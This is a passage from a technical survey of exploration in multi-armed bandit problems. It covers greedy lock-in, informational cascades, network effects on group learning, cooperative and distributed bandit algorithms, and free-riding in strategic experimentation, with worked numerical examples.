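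Early failures can leave later agents with no reason to experiment privately. Suppose an agent has five choices, the expected mean of arm 1 is 2/3, and agents consider every mean of arm 2 equally likely, so its expected mean is 1/2. Trying arm 2 could be worthwhile, because four straight successes would raise its expected mean to 5/6. But if early agents see arm 2 fail twice, four straight successes would raise its expected mean only to 5/8, which is still below 2/3. The agent then has no reason to try arm 2, because even the best luck would not make it prefer that arm by its last choice.

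The next agent has the same information about arm 2 and the same number of choices, so it comes to the same conclusion. With positive probability, the expected mean of arm 1 stays high enough that nobody tries arm 2 again, and no further evidence about arm 2 accumulates.

With longer episodes, it takes a longer run of failures to rule out arm 2 for certain. If each agent has 20 choices, arm 2 has to fail ten times in a row before its expected mean would stay below 2/3 even after 19 straight successes. When its true mean is 0.8, the chance of ten straight failures is about one in ten million, compared with 4% for two. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins's lower bound on the chance of lock-in also shrinks exponentially in m. The true chance may be much higher, because agents can stop trying arm 2 as soon as the likely gain is smaller than the expected loss. How that chance depends on m is an open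 question.

The model includes a small cost per choice to rule out experiments that agents make out of indifference. Suppose choices are free, agents cannot skip, and only an agent's best reward counts. An agent whose first choice succeeds then does not care what it chooses next, and if it picks at random, both arms keep being tried forever and the group learns which is better. The result also assumes that agents see the full history. Nobody yet knows what happens when they see only part of it, even if each agent chooses only once. With more than two arms, the proof covers cases where two arms look much better than the rest at the start.

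### Problems in which one arm tells agents about another

In all these models, a result from one arm gives no information about the other. But agents often know how arms are related. A seller, for example, knows that demand falls as the price rises. A greedy agent can then use the record to estimate the rewards of all the arms together. In the model of Slivkins and colleagues, the agents have a list of possible reward functions, each of which assigns a mean reward to every arm. In each round, they find the function that best fits the record by least squares and choose the best arm under that function.

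Slivkins and colleagues define a condition, self-identifiability, that determines whether this works. A problem is self-identifiable if, for every suboptimal arm, knowing the arm's exact mean is enough to rule it out as the best. This means that the arm is not the best under any function on the list that agrees with that mean.

For example, suppose that agents know the two arms' means add up to 1.1, and the true means are 0.6 and 0.5. If the group keeps choosing the worse arm, that arm's average approaches 0.5. Agents can then infer that the other arm's mean is about 0.6, so they switch to it without having tried it again. The better arm's bad start does not matter, because the worse arm's results eventually outweigh it.

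Many natural relations between arms are not strong enough to prevent lock-in. Suppose each product has or lacks each of two features, coded as +1 and −1, and its mean reward is the sum of each code times an unknown weight. With true weights of 0.5 and 0.2, the product with both features earns 0.7 and the product with only the first earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the weights were instead 0.2 and −0.1, the product with only the first feature would still earn 0.3, but it would be the best one available, since the product with both would earn only 0.1. A group that always chooses the product with only the first feature sees an average of 0.3 in both cases and cannot tell them apart. That product is a decoy in the sense of the previous section.

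Slivkins and colleagues prove that, for any finite list, self-identifiability determines whether a greedy group can get stuck. If the problem is self-identifiable, greedy regret grows at most logarithmically, whatever the initial data. If it is not, a decoy exists, and a greedy group that starts with one result per arm gets stuck on it with positive probability. That probability may be very small, because the general lower bound on it shrinks exponentially with the number of arms. They prove a similar result for infinite lists, but it leaves some borderline cases undecided.

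They also checked several standard types of problem and found that almost every problem has a decoy when rewards are linear in the arms' features, when rewards are polynomials of a single number such as a price, or when agents know only that similar arms have similar rewards.

When greedy choice succeeds, it does so mainly because the problem is easy. Slivkins and colleagues show that on self-identifiable problems, regret grows more slowly than T under any rule that avoids an arm once the data have determined its mean and shown that it is not the best. Success on these problems does not depend on deliberate exploration.

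### Varied circumstances

A product may suit one customer and not the next. Bandit theorists describe this with a context, a set of facts about the current round that the agent sees before choosing. In a linear model, each arm has a list of features that depends on the context, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of those features. The weights are unknown and are the same for all arms and customers.

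Variation in the features can replace exploration. Suppose the group in the example above always chooses the product with only the first feature, but this product's features are (0.9, −1) for some customers and (1, −0.9) for others. The true weights give average rewards of 0.25 and 0.32 for the two types of customer, while the misleading weights predict 0.28 and 0.29. Only the true weights fit both averages, so the record eventually shows that the other product is better, although nobody has chosen it.

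Slivkins and colleagues prove that a finite linear problem is self-identifiable if each arm's features vary independently of the other arms' and, over the possible contexts, cover every direction. The variation can be very small, but then it takes more data to tell the candidate weights apart. In earlier work that they cite, random noise with standard deviation σ is added to every feature, and the regret bound is of order √T/σ, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving σ doubles the bound.

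These requirements are strong. If one arm has a feature that no other arm shares, as a new type of product does, agents cannot learn that feature's weight from the other arms, however much the customers differ. Slivkins and colleagues construct problems like this that have decoys. The linear form is also needed, because it lets agents draw conclusions about arms they have not tried. If agents know only that similar arms earn similar rewards in similar contexts, almost every problem has a decoy even when contexts vary.

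Contexts can remove exploration that would otherwise happen. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) requires every arm to earn at least a set amount of revenue. With a single context, this requirement forces a greedy learner to play every arm, and its regret grows more slowly than T. Now suppose there are two equally important contexts, where arm 1 earns 1 in the first and 2 in the second, and arm 2 earns 2 in the first and 1 in the second. A learner that plays arm 1 in the first context and arm 2 in the second earns 1 from each. If the required amount is only 0.1, both arms meet it, so nothing forces the learner to try swapping them, which would double its revenue.

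### Many good arms

Having very many good arms also helps, although the group may still lock in. Suppose there are 1,000 arms whose means are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the group tries each one once. About 500 succeed. Greedy agents then choose an arm with a perfect record until it fails, then switch to another with a perfect record. An arm with a mean of 0.5 usually fails within a few tries, while an arm with a mean of 0.99 takes about 100 tries on average to fail.

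Once no arm has a perfect record, each arm has failed exactly once, and the group has lost 1,000 rewards in total. The arms with the best records are now those that went longest before failing, and nearly all of them are excellent. The group may never find the best arm, but it loses little by settling on one that is almost as good.

Theorists have proved that greedy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, in several settings of this kind. One example that Banihashem and colleagues cite has many more than √T arms (many more than 1,000 for a million rounds), with means drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Zhou and colleagues note that a similar analysis by Bayati and colleagues (2020) requires at least 256 arms for a run of 5,000 rounds.

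Adding arms protects the group only if many of the new arms are close to the best. As the previous section showed, extra mediocre arms make lock-in more likely.

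## Copying, communication and dividing the search

In the models so far, agents saw every earlier choice and every result. Members of most real groups see less. A diner can see which restaurant is full but not whether the people there like the food, and a robot in a network may hear only from its neighbors. What agents see of one another affects how the group fails and what would help.

### Seeing choices but not results

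Suppose people choose one after another between two options, and one option is better for everybody. Each person has a private signal, a piece of evidence that points to the better option 70% of the time. Each person also sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them, and nobody sees any results. Sensible people in this position soon stop using their own evidence, a result shown independently in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992).

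Assume that people whose evidence is evenly balanced follow their own signal.

1. The first person follows the signal.
2. The second person can infer the first signal from the first choice. If the two signals agree, the second person makes the same choice. If they conflict, the evidence is balanced and the second person follows the private signal. Either way, the choice reveals the signal.
3. If the first two chose the same option, the third person knows of two signals for it and has at most one against it. The third person therefore chooses it whatever the private signal is.
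4. That choice reveals nothing, so the fourth person is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that. This is an informational cascade.
5. If the first two chose differently, their signals cancel out and the third person starts afresh.

Two signals are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. They disagree with probability 0.42, and the process then restarts. The chance that the cascade is wrong is therefore 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is 0.42⁵, or about 1%.

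A crowd of a million is then no better informed than its first few members. A majority vote among five people with independent signals would also be wrong about 16% of the time, and a vote among 25 would be wrong less than 2%. The next table shows that small changes to the rules make a large difference with the same 70% signals.

| What people see and do | Long-run chance of a wrong choice |
| --- | --- |
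| Nobody sees anyone else | 30% |
| People see choices and follow their own signal when the evidence is balanced | 16% |
| People see choices and toss a coin when the evidence is balanced | 25% |
| As in the second row, but the first person's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone knows it | 29% |
| As in the second row, but the first 25 people choose without seeing anyone | About 1% |
| People see all earlier signals | Falls toward zero |

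The 1992 model of Bikhchandani and colleagues uses the coin toss. This does harm because the second person sometimes copies the first despite a conflicting private signal, and the third person cannot tell when this has happened. In their 2021 survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues point out that a slightly overconfident second person, who always follows their own signal, would improve the decisions of everyone who comes later.

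If the first person is slightly better informed than the others, the second person defers to the first even with a conflicting signal. Everyone after that does the same, so the whole crowd relies on one signal. The survey notes that, according to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in order of increasing seniority so that junior judges could not simply follow their elders.

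In Banerjee's example, 100 people choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B, with A very slightly favored at the outset. Ninety-nine people have private signals for B, but the one person with a signal for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so the second person relies on A's slight initial advantage and also goes to A. Everyone else does the same, although the combined evidence for B is overwhelming. If the second person had followed their own signal, the third would have gone to B, and so would everyone after that.

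People who ignore their own signals do what is best for themselves but deprive later people of information. Banerjee notes that before people know their places in line, they might all agree to keep the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. In a group of 1,000 whose signals are each correct 70% of the time, about 156 people choose wrongly on average when everyone can see earlier choices. If the first 25 cannot see them, about 19 people choose wrongly, including 7 or 8 of those 25.

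Cascades need choices with only a few options, so that many different states of evidence lead to the same choice. If people could choose any amount on a scale, a small difference in evidence would usually change the amount slightly, and later people could infer the evidence from it.

Some evidence from people fits the model. The survey describes field experiments in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed others' incorrect choices against their own signals. It also describes online music markets in which people could see what others had downloaded. When the experimenters ran several of these markets independently, the popularity rankings agreed only weakly. This shows that early choices influence later ones, but it is weaker evidence of error because songs have no single right answer.

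### Why a wrong cascade differs from lock-in

Under lock-in, the evidence that would correct the group's mistake does not exist, whereas in a cascade it exists but stays private. Banihashem and colleagues illustrate the difference with a planner who makes everyone's choices. In a cascade model, a planner who knew all the signals would only have to exploit them, but in their own model the planner would also have to explore.

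Persuading people to publish their signals ends a wrong cascade, but it doesn't help a locked-in group, which has already published everything it knows. Cascades are also fragile. If two signals started a cascade and a public report as reliable as one private signal then points the other way, the public evidence favors the cascade's action by only one signal. The next person with a contrary signal therefore follows that signal, and choices carry information again.

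Both failures can occur together. The survey gives an example in which option a pays either 1 or −1 and option b pays either 2 or −2, all equally likely, and a single try shows everyone what an option pays. Suppose the first person tries a and it pays 1. Someone who has a signal favoring b that is right 70% of the time, and who knows nothing else about b, expects it to pay 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. This person therefore takes the certain 1 from a, and nobody else learns of the favorable signal. If people compared signals and found two more for b than against it, the chance that b pays 2 would be 84%, its expected payment would be 1.38, and somebody would try it.

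The survey cites work by Le, Subramanian and Berry (2016) in which people post reviews after choosing, and more precise reviews can make a wrong cascade more likely. People may stop using their own signals earlier when the public evidence is stronger, and the harm from this can outweigh the direct benefit of the added precision.

### One shared history or ten separate ones

When agents do see results, sharing them has a drawback, because agents who don't communicate are very unlikely to all lock in. In the earlier example with one initial result per arm, a greedy agent locked in immediately with probability 0.2. Among ten such agents who never communicate, two lock in immediately on average, and the chance that all ten do is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Even if each agent's chance is 0.42, the upper limit for lock-in at any time, all ten lock in only about once in 6,000 cases.

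Now suppose the ten agents all act on one such history. With probability 0.2, all ten lock in to the worse arm together. The average loss per agent is the same as before, but there may now be nobody in the group who knows the better arm, whereas a group of separate learners almost always contains someone who does.

But sharing also gives every agent more data. If each of the ten agents contributes its initial results, the record starts with ten results per arm, and the chance that nobody tries the better arm again falls to about 0.11. With 100 agents, it falls to about 0.006. Sharing therefore removes most of the risk for a large group, as long as the members' first results are independent.

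The agents can have much of both benefits if they learn apart first and share later. Suppose ten agents learn separately for 1,000 rounds. Two of them lose 0.1 per round, which costs the group about 200 units of reward. When they then compare results, nearly every group finds the better arm. Agents who share from the start lose an average of 0.11 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.11 units per round as a group, which adds up to 200 after about 1,800 rounds and keeps growing. Sharing at once is better for a short task, and learning apart first is better for a long one. (These figures leave out agents and groups that get stuck later.)

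### Sparse and dense networks

A network lies between these extremes. Each agent sees its neighbors' choices and results, and results take longer to reach more distant agents. In a ring of 100 agents, a result takes 50 rounds to reach the opposite side, compared with one round if every agent is linked to every other.

In *Learning from Neighbours*, Bala and Goyal (1998) studied agents who repeatedly and simultaneously choose, each taking the option that looks best from the results it has seen. They proved that in a connected network everyone earns the same in the long run, because an agent who sees a neighbor doing better eventually switches. Everyone may still settle on the worse option. The risk is high if all agents watch the same few, whom Bala and Goyal call the royal family, because a run of bad luck with the better option in that group discourages everybody at once. If a very large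 society has many agents whose neighborhoods do not overlap, some of them will have good luck with the better option and keep using it, and others will learn from them. This result depends on assumptions about the agents' beliefs. Banihashem and colleagues remark that the same assumptions would largely make greedy choice work in their own model too.

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) applies this kind of model to scientists. Each scientist chooses between an old method with a known success rate and a new method that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Only the new method produces informative results, so research stops for good once everyone believes the new method is worse. In the paper's simulations, scientists in a ring, who shared results only with their neighbors, settled on the better method more often than scientists who all shared results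 with one another, but they took longer. Bad early results spread slowly around a ring, so some scientists are still testing the new method when better results arrive.

*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) illustrates the point with research on stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. They returned to it in the 1980s, when it turned out to be right. Zollman also found that stubbornness can protect a densely linked group, because some scientists with strong initial beliefs keep testing the unpopular method. Groups that were both stubborn and sparsely linked did worse, because they failed to agree for a very long time.

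Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, found a similar trade-off for a different reason. Their simulated agents worked on a problem with many interacting yes-or-no choices. Each agent copied a neighbor who had a better solution, and otherwise tried a small change to its own. Results contained no noise, so bad luck could not mislead the agents. Agents in dense networks improved quickly, but they soon all held the same solution, which left little variety to build on. Agents in sparse networks improved more slowly at first but ended with better solutions.

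Later work limits these conclusions. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied the parameters of Zollman's model and found that sparse links help only when learning is hard, meaning that there are few scientists, the experiments are small and the new method is barely better. Otherwise, the dense network is about as reliable and much faster. This agrees with the arithmetic above, where the risk from one shared record shrinks quickly as the record grows.

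Experiments with people have given mixed results on which networks search best. In *Propagation of Innovations in Networked Groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), participants guessed numbers and saw their network neighbors' scores. Networks of local cliques did better on problems that needed broad search, and networks with more long-range links did better on easier ones. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012), groups of 16 people searched a map for the most rewarding spot. Networks with short paths between members did better, even though features of the map should have favored long paths. Unlike the simulated agents, people changed how much they explored depending on their network, so a rule for network design that assumes fixed behavior may fail with them.

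### Pooling estimates among agents who explore

Greedy agents benefit from sparse links because they explore only by accident, and early agreement ends that exploration. Agents that explore on purpose, for example with UCB, do not have this problem, and more data mostly saves them repeated work. If ten agents each run UCB alone for a million rounds, with a gap of 0.1 between two arms, the upper bound on their combined regret is about 11,000. The bound for a single learner making all ten million choices is about 1,300.

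Landgren, Srivastava and Leonard (2021) show in *Distributed cooperative decision making in multi-agent multi-armed bandits* how agents can come close to this without a central record. For each arm, every agent keeps running estimates of the group's total reward and number of tries, both per agent. In each round, the agent adds its own new result to these estimates and then averages them with its neighbors' estimates. It estimates the arm's mean reward by dividing the reward figure by the number of tries.

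For example, if only the first of two linked agents has tried an arm, once, for a reward of 1, its reward total and number of tries are both 1, and the second agent's are both 0. After averaging, both agents hold 0.5 for each quantity, so both estimate the mean reward at 1. Multiplying the averaged number of tries by the group size gives the correct count of one.

The agents have to track totals because averaging their estimates directly would give the wrong result. If one agent has one success in one try and another has 50 successes in 99 tries, the average of their estimates is about 0.75, but the pooled estimate is 0.51.

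Each agent then follows a version of UCB in which an action's bonus is roughly proportional to √(ln t / (M·n)), where M is the group size and n is the agent's estimate of the average number of times each member has tried that action. This is the bonus for a single learner with all M·n of the group's tries, plus a small correction for information that has not arrived yet. Agents need to know M but not the shape of the network.

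Landgren and colleagues prove that the group's total regret grows logarithmically, and that the main term is within a constant factor of the best that a central planner could achieve. The network's shape affects only a term that grows more slowly. In their simulations with 100 agents and two arms, regret fell as the probability of a link between each pair of agents rose from 0.05 to 1.

Regret is uneven across agents, though. In a star network with one central and four outer agents, the group did poorly, but the central agent had lower regret than any agent in a fully linked group. The outer agents did most of the exploring, and the central agent received all their results.

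### Splitting up the arms

Agents can also save effort by each exploring only some of the arms. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Heterogeneous Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chawla, Vial and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a method of this kind that needs very little communication. Every agent has a small permanent set of arms and up to two temporary ones. It runs UCB on these for a while, then asks a randomly chosen agent which arm that agent has played most. With 100 arms, the answer takes seven bits. The first agent adds this arm to its set, keeps its own most-played arm, and drops the other temporary arms.

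Once a phase is long enough, UCB plays the best arm in an agent's set far more often than the others, so an agent that has the best arm overall will eventually recommend it. Each agent that receives the recommendation tests the arm and passes it on, so the recommendation spreads like a rumor. When N agents all face the same problem with K arms, each agent's regret is proportional to about K/N + 1 with cooperation and to K without it. With 100 arms and 20 agents, that is 6 compared with 100, ignoring constants.

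The method fails if no agent starts with the best arm, because agents can recommend only arms they have played. Every agent's regret then grows linearly. The agents can avoid this by dividing the arms exactly, five each in this example. If they cannot coordinate even that much, they can draw larger sets at random, though each agent then has more arms to search. With 24 random arms each, the chance that all 20 agents miss the best arm is 0.76²⁰, or about 0.4%.

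Chawla and colleagues also allow agents to have different best arms without knowing who shares their tastes. In their example, some users of a review site want the best Neapolitan pizza and others the best Detroit style, but recommendations don't specify the style. Each agent tests recommended arms on its own problem, so a bad recommendation wastes some tries but does not permanently mislead the agent. With M different problems, regret is proportional to about M·K/N + M. For four problems, 100 arms and 20 agents, this is 24, which is much lower than 100.

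### Identical agents acting at once

When agents share data perfectly and act at the same time, UCB leads them all to the same arm. It is deterministic, so agents with the same record calculate the same totals. In the earlier UCB example, a single learner would try the uncertain arm 54 times in a row and then return to the other. If 100 agents choose at once from that record, all 100 try the uncertain arm. The waste is much greater when there are many uncertain arms, because 100 agents could have tested them all in one round.

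Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with ten parallel chains. An agent picks a chain at the start, cannot switch, and receives a reward only after the chain's last step. Agents start at different times and share all results immediately. Before any results come in, all chains have the same expected reward, but their uncertainty differs slightly, with variances from 101 to 110.

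When agents in a group use an optimistic rule like UCB, they all try the chain with variance 110 until a few results arrive, then the next chain, and so on. Later agents therefore have less information than if the early ones had tested different chains. In the simulations, 100,000 of these agents were needed to match the average regret of 100 agents who randomized their choices.

In Thompson sampling, each agent draws its own random values, but this may not be enough for tasks that take many steps if agents draw new values at each step. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy use a second example, a line of 100 positions with the start in the middle. One end gives a large reward and the other an equally large penalty, and agents do not know which is which. Once one agent reaches either end, all the agents know which end gives the reward.

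An agent that redraws its beliefs at every step keeps changing direction. After its 150 steps, it is typically about 12 positions from the start, while the ends are 49 and 50 positions away. Adding more agents did not improve the average result. Optimistic agents did well here because they all walked toward the same end, and reaching one end is enough to learn the answer.

In seed sampling, Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's solution, each agent gets a random number z for each arm at the start and keeps it. The agent values an arm with estimated mean m and standard deviation s at m + s·z. All agents share m and s, which change as results arrive, but each has its own z.

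Suppose that, in the record, arm A has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while arm B has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Each agent values an arm at its average plus the agent's seed for that arm times the standard deviation. An agent with a seed of 0 for A and 1 for B values the arms at 0.6 and 0.7, so it tries B. An agent with seeds of 0 and −1 values B at only 0.3, so it chooses A. Different seeds thus lead agents to try different arms, and fixed seeds keep each agent's choices consistent from one step to the next. If further tries leave B's average at 0.5 but reduce its standard deviation to 0.05, the first agent values B at 0.55 and returns to A.

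In an alternative version, each agent has a fixed set of random errors and adds them to the observed rewards before estimating the means. Agents with the same data then fit slightly different models.

In a harder test, 10,000 agents looked for the most rewarding ten-step path through a random network of 100 points. Compared with seed sampling, total regret was 49.9% higher for the optimistic agents and 191% higher for agents that redrew their beliefs at each step. On this task, failing to stick to a plan increased regret much more than duplicating one another's work did. *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Van Roy, 2018) extends seed sampling to problems too large to estimate every quantity separately.

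*Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that seed sampling assumes identical environments for all agents. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy tested seed sampling in simulations and left a mathematical theory of its efficiency to later work.

The model of optimism from the previous section suggests that 100 agents who kept the same seeds forever could still lock in after a bad enough start. For rewards of 0 or 1, an arm's standard deviation after n tries is about 0.5/√n, so a seed of z adds as much as an optimist's bonus with η = z²/4. The highest of 100 seeds for a given arm is about 2.5 on average, which corresponds to an η of about 1.6. Newcomers with fresh seeds would remove the risk of lock-in, because each has some chance of trying the neglected arm.

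### Groups whose members come and go

Newcomers can also add to a group's regret if they bring poor estimates or different needs. Most work on cooperative bandits assumes a fixed group. *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) studies groups where agents can join or leave at any time and an arm's mean reward can differ between agents. Earlier work by Xu and Klabjan (2026) allowed random arrivals but assumed the same rewards for every agent.

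In Xu's model, the group aims to choose the arm with the highest average reward over the agents present. This arm can change even if no agent's rewards do. Suppose two agents each earn 0.8 from arm 1 and 0.5 from arm 2, so arm 1 is best. Then a third agent joins, earning 0 from arm 1 and 0.9 from arm 2. The averages are now 0.53 and 0.63, so arm 2 is best.

Xu measures a newcomer's ignorance by its largest error in estimating any arm's mean reward when it arrives. The group loses at most about twice this error in the newcomer's first round, plus the regret from learning its rewards while it stays. Suppose one agent arrives each round with an error of 0.1 and leaves after that round. Over 1,000 rounds, the bound for these arrivals is 200 units of regret. Xu also proves that no method can guarantee less than 50. Regret in such a group grows linearly with the number of arrivals, even if its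 members explore well and share everything, because agents leave before the group can learn what suits them.

If all agents have the same rewards, a newcomer can adopt the group's estimates, and its initial error shrinks as the shared record grows. If rewards differ but the group becomes so large that newcomers no longer change which arm is best, regret stops growing once the group has identified that arm.

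Xu also considers whether the agents should all choose the same arm in each round or divide the search. When they divide it, most agents take the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. The method assigns a few others to test the arms that could still be better and whose results would reduce the uncertainty most. Dividing the search lowers the part of the regret bound that grows with group size but adds regret from the extra tests, so it gives a better bound only when each test is informative enough. An agent that makes a test gives up some expected reward, and Xu's method does not account for whether agents would accept the tests it assigns.

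## Leaving exploration to others, and how to reward it

When a greedy program shares data with one that runs UCB, the greedy program escapes lock-in while the UCB program bears the loss from exploring. A selfish agent would rather be the greedy one. Economists call this free-riding, and it occurs even among agents who plan far ahead, because everyone can use the result of a trial but only the agent who ran it bears the loss.

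Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris began the study of this problem, known as strategic experimentation, in 1999 with a model in which rewards fluctuate continuously. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, replaced the fluctuations with occasional lump sums, which makes the mathematics much simpler.

### When to give up on a risky arm

In the exponential bandit of Keller and colleagues, each of N agents has the same two arms. The safe arm pays a known amount s per unit of time. The risky arm is either good for everybody or bad for everybody. A bad one never pays. A good one pays lump sums at random moments, with an average of λ payments and a total of g per unit of time, where g is more than s. Agents see one another's choices and payoffs, and they discount future rewards at a rate r. The arms might be an established drug and a new one,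 with health authorities in different regions deciding how many patients get each.

All agents hold the same belief p, the probability that the risky arm is good. One lump sum proves that the arm is good, and everyone then uses it forever. Until then, each moment spent on the risky arm without a lump sum lowers p.

With s = 1 and g = 2, an agent who cares only about the present leaves the risky arm once p falls below 1/2. An agent who looks ahead stays longer. Suppose such an agent works alone and is deciding whether to spend one more moment on the risky arm.

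1. Per unit of time, this costs s − gp, the difference between what the safe arm pays and what the risky arm pays on average.
2. A lump sum arrives with probability λp per unit of time.
3. Its arrival would raise the agent's income from s to g forever, which is worth (g − s)/r after discounting.
4. If no lump sum arrives, the agent stops, as it was about to do anyway, and loses nothing more.

The agent therefore stops when s − gp = λp(g − s)/r. With m = r/λ, solving for p gives the lone agent's cutoff:

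p₁ = ms / ((m + 1)(g − s) + ms).

If N agents cooperate, a lump sum for one of them benefits all N, so the gain is N times as large. The cooperative cutoff has the same formula, with m + N in place of m + 1. Keller and colleagues prove that both cutoffs are optimal.

m measures how impatient the agents are relative to how fast they learn. When m = 1, a payoff delayed by the average wait for a good arm's first lump sum is worth 37% of its full value. With m = 1, s = 1 and g = 2, the lone agent stops exploring when its belief falls to 1/3, while four cooperating agents continue until their belief falls to 1/6.

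Free-riding begins between these two cutoffs. At a belief of 1/4, an explorer gives up 1/2 per unit of time and brings an expected gain of 1/4 to each of the four agents, including itself. The group's total gain of 1 exceeds the explorer's loss, but the explorer's own gain does not.

### What the agents do when each decides alone

Keller and colleagues look for Nash equilibria in which each agent's choice depends only on the current belief. In the only such equilibrium where all agents follow the same rule, they give up on the risky arm when the belief that it is good falls to 1/3, however many agents there are. Four agents therefore explore no more in total than one agent would.

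They also explore more slowly. Agents in this model can divide their time between the arms, and in the example the four use the risky arm full time only at beliefs above about 0.48. At a belief of 0.4, each spends less than 5% of its time on the risky arm. Their combined time on it is about 18% of one agent's time, whereas a lone agent with the same belief would use it full time.

Agents can do better by taking turns. No equilibrium has every agent explore down to a fixed cutoff belief, even if the cutoffs differ between agents. With two agents, the one that free-rides at low beliefs expects a higher future payoff, which makes it more willing to explore at slightly higher beliefs. At those beliefs, the agent that was meant to do all the exploring would rather let the other explore, so the two have to swap roles at least once. Groups that share the burden more equally explore faster and earn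 more in total.

With a finite number of swaps, exploration still ends at 1/3. The agent who takes the last turn stops where a lone agent would, because nobody will explore afterwards in return. Keller and colleagues also construct equilibria with infinitely many swaps and ever shorter turns, so that no turn is the last. Exploration in these equilibria can approach the cooperative cutoff of 1/6, although only one agent at a time explores at the lowest beliefs. These equilibria depend on agents being able to switch at any instant, and Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019) point out in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* that they have no counterpart when agents can switch only at regular intervals.

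Bolton and Harris found an "encouragement effect" that works against free-riding. An agent may explore a little longer, hoping that good news will bring the others back to the risky arm to produce more information. According to *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010), this requires that one agent's exploration makes others more likely to explore later, and that their later exploration is useful to the first agent. The exponential bandit does not meet the second condition, because after one lump sum there is nothing left to learn. When good news is only suggestive, the effect exists but may be modest. In an example with five agents by Hörner and colleagues, a lone agent stops exploring when its belief that the risky arm is good falls to 0.45, and a cooperating group stops at 0.27. The five agents acting separately, all by the same rule, stop at 0.40.

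These results assume that agents respond only to the current belief. Hörner and colleagues also let them respond to past behavior. If one agent stops exploring too early, all the others stop too, and the first agent loses the information they would have produced. This threat works only if the others would carry it out. Suppose an agent stops too early and the others' latest trials then bring good news. If the news raises the belief only slightly, the belief stays below the cutoff above which a lone agent would explore. Below that cutoff, nobody wants to explore unless others do too, so the threat is credible.

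On this basis, Hörner and colleagues prove that the group can come arbitrarily close to the cooperative outcome if rewards include a continuous random fluctuation that carries information about the arm, and if agents can revise their choices often enough. If a single success proves that an arm is good, as in the exponential bandit, everyone switches to that arm after the success and no punishment is possible. Even in the best equilibrium, agents then stop exploring at the same cutoff as a lone agent, although they all explore at full speed until they reach it.

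People may not find this equilibrium even though it exists. Hörner and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Hoelzemann and Klein (2020) on the exponential bandit. Participants took turns, much as in the equilibria of Keller and colleagues, instead of following the simple cutoff rule of the best equilibrium.

Agents in all these models also see what the others earn. Without this information, as in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), they cannot rely on a shared belief to coordinate.

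### Whether long-lived agents can lock in

The cutoffs show that long-lived agents who discount the future can fail to learn the best arm. An agent could keep trying the risky arm until it knew the truth, but it chooses to stop earlier, and the arm it gives up may be good. This is an exception to the claim by Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, whose own agents each make only a few choices, that learning failures "cannot happen" among long-lived agents. Their reason is essentially that each long-lived agent can eventually learn the best arm alone.

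If the agents spend a total of X units of time on a good arm, the probability that it pays nothing is e^(−λX). By Bayes' rule, the odds that the arm is good, p/(1 − p), shrink by the same factor when it pays nothing. The probability that the group abandons a good arm therefore equals the odds at the cutoff divided by the odds at the start. For a lone agent who starts at a belief of 1/2 and stops at 1/3, the odds fall from 1 to 1/2, so it abandons a good arm half the time. Four cooperating agents who start at the same belief stop at 1/6, where the odds are 1/5, so they abandon a good arm a fifth of the time.

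The next table shows the same calculation for other degrees of impatience, again with s = 1, g = 2 and a starting belief of 1/2. The middle column also applies to a group of any size in the symmetric free-riding equilibrium, because such a group stops exploring at the same belief as a lone agent.

| Impatience, m = r/λ | Chance that a lone agent abandons a good arm | Chance that four cooperating agents do |
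| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 91% | 71% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 2.4% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.25% |

If the starting belief is at or below the cutoff, nobody tries the risky arm. Keller and colleagues note that agents sometimes abandon a good arm, and that this happens less often when agents are more patient or more of them cooperate.

A lone agent that stops at the cutoff is acting in its own interest, since the expected benefit of continuing no longer makes up for the expected loss. Even a perfectly coordinated group accepts some risk of lock-in. With m = 1, free-riding accounts for the difference between 20% and 50%.

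Long-lived agents always learn in the limit where they stop discounting, because the cutoff then falls to zero. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2019) studies agents who do not discount and who also receive a weak, free signal about the risky arm, such as reviews in a guidebook. These agents learn the truth whatever they do, but they still leave exploration to one another. For s = 1 and g = 2, a belief of 1/4 and a negligible free signal, each of four agents spends about a sixth of its time on the risky arm in equilibrium, so together they explore two thirds as much as one agent would alone. Free-riding delays the discovery of a good arm when agents are perfectly patient, and can prevent it when they are not.

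### Recommendations that hide some information

Agents who choose only once have even less reason to explore than long-lived ones. A platform that sees everyone's results can sometimes persuade them to explore without paying them, by controlling what they know. Researchers call this incentivized exploration.

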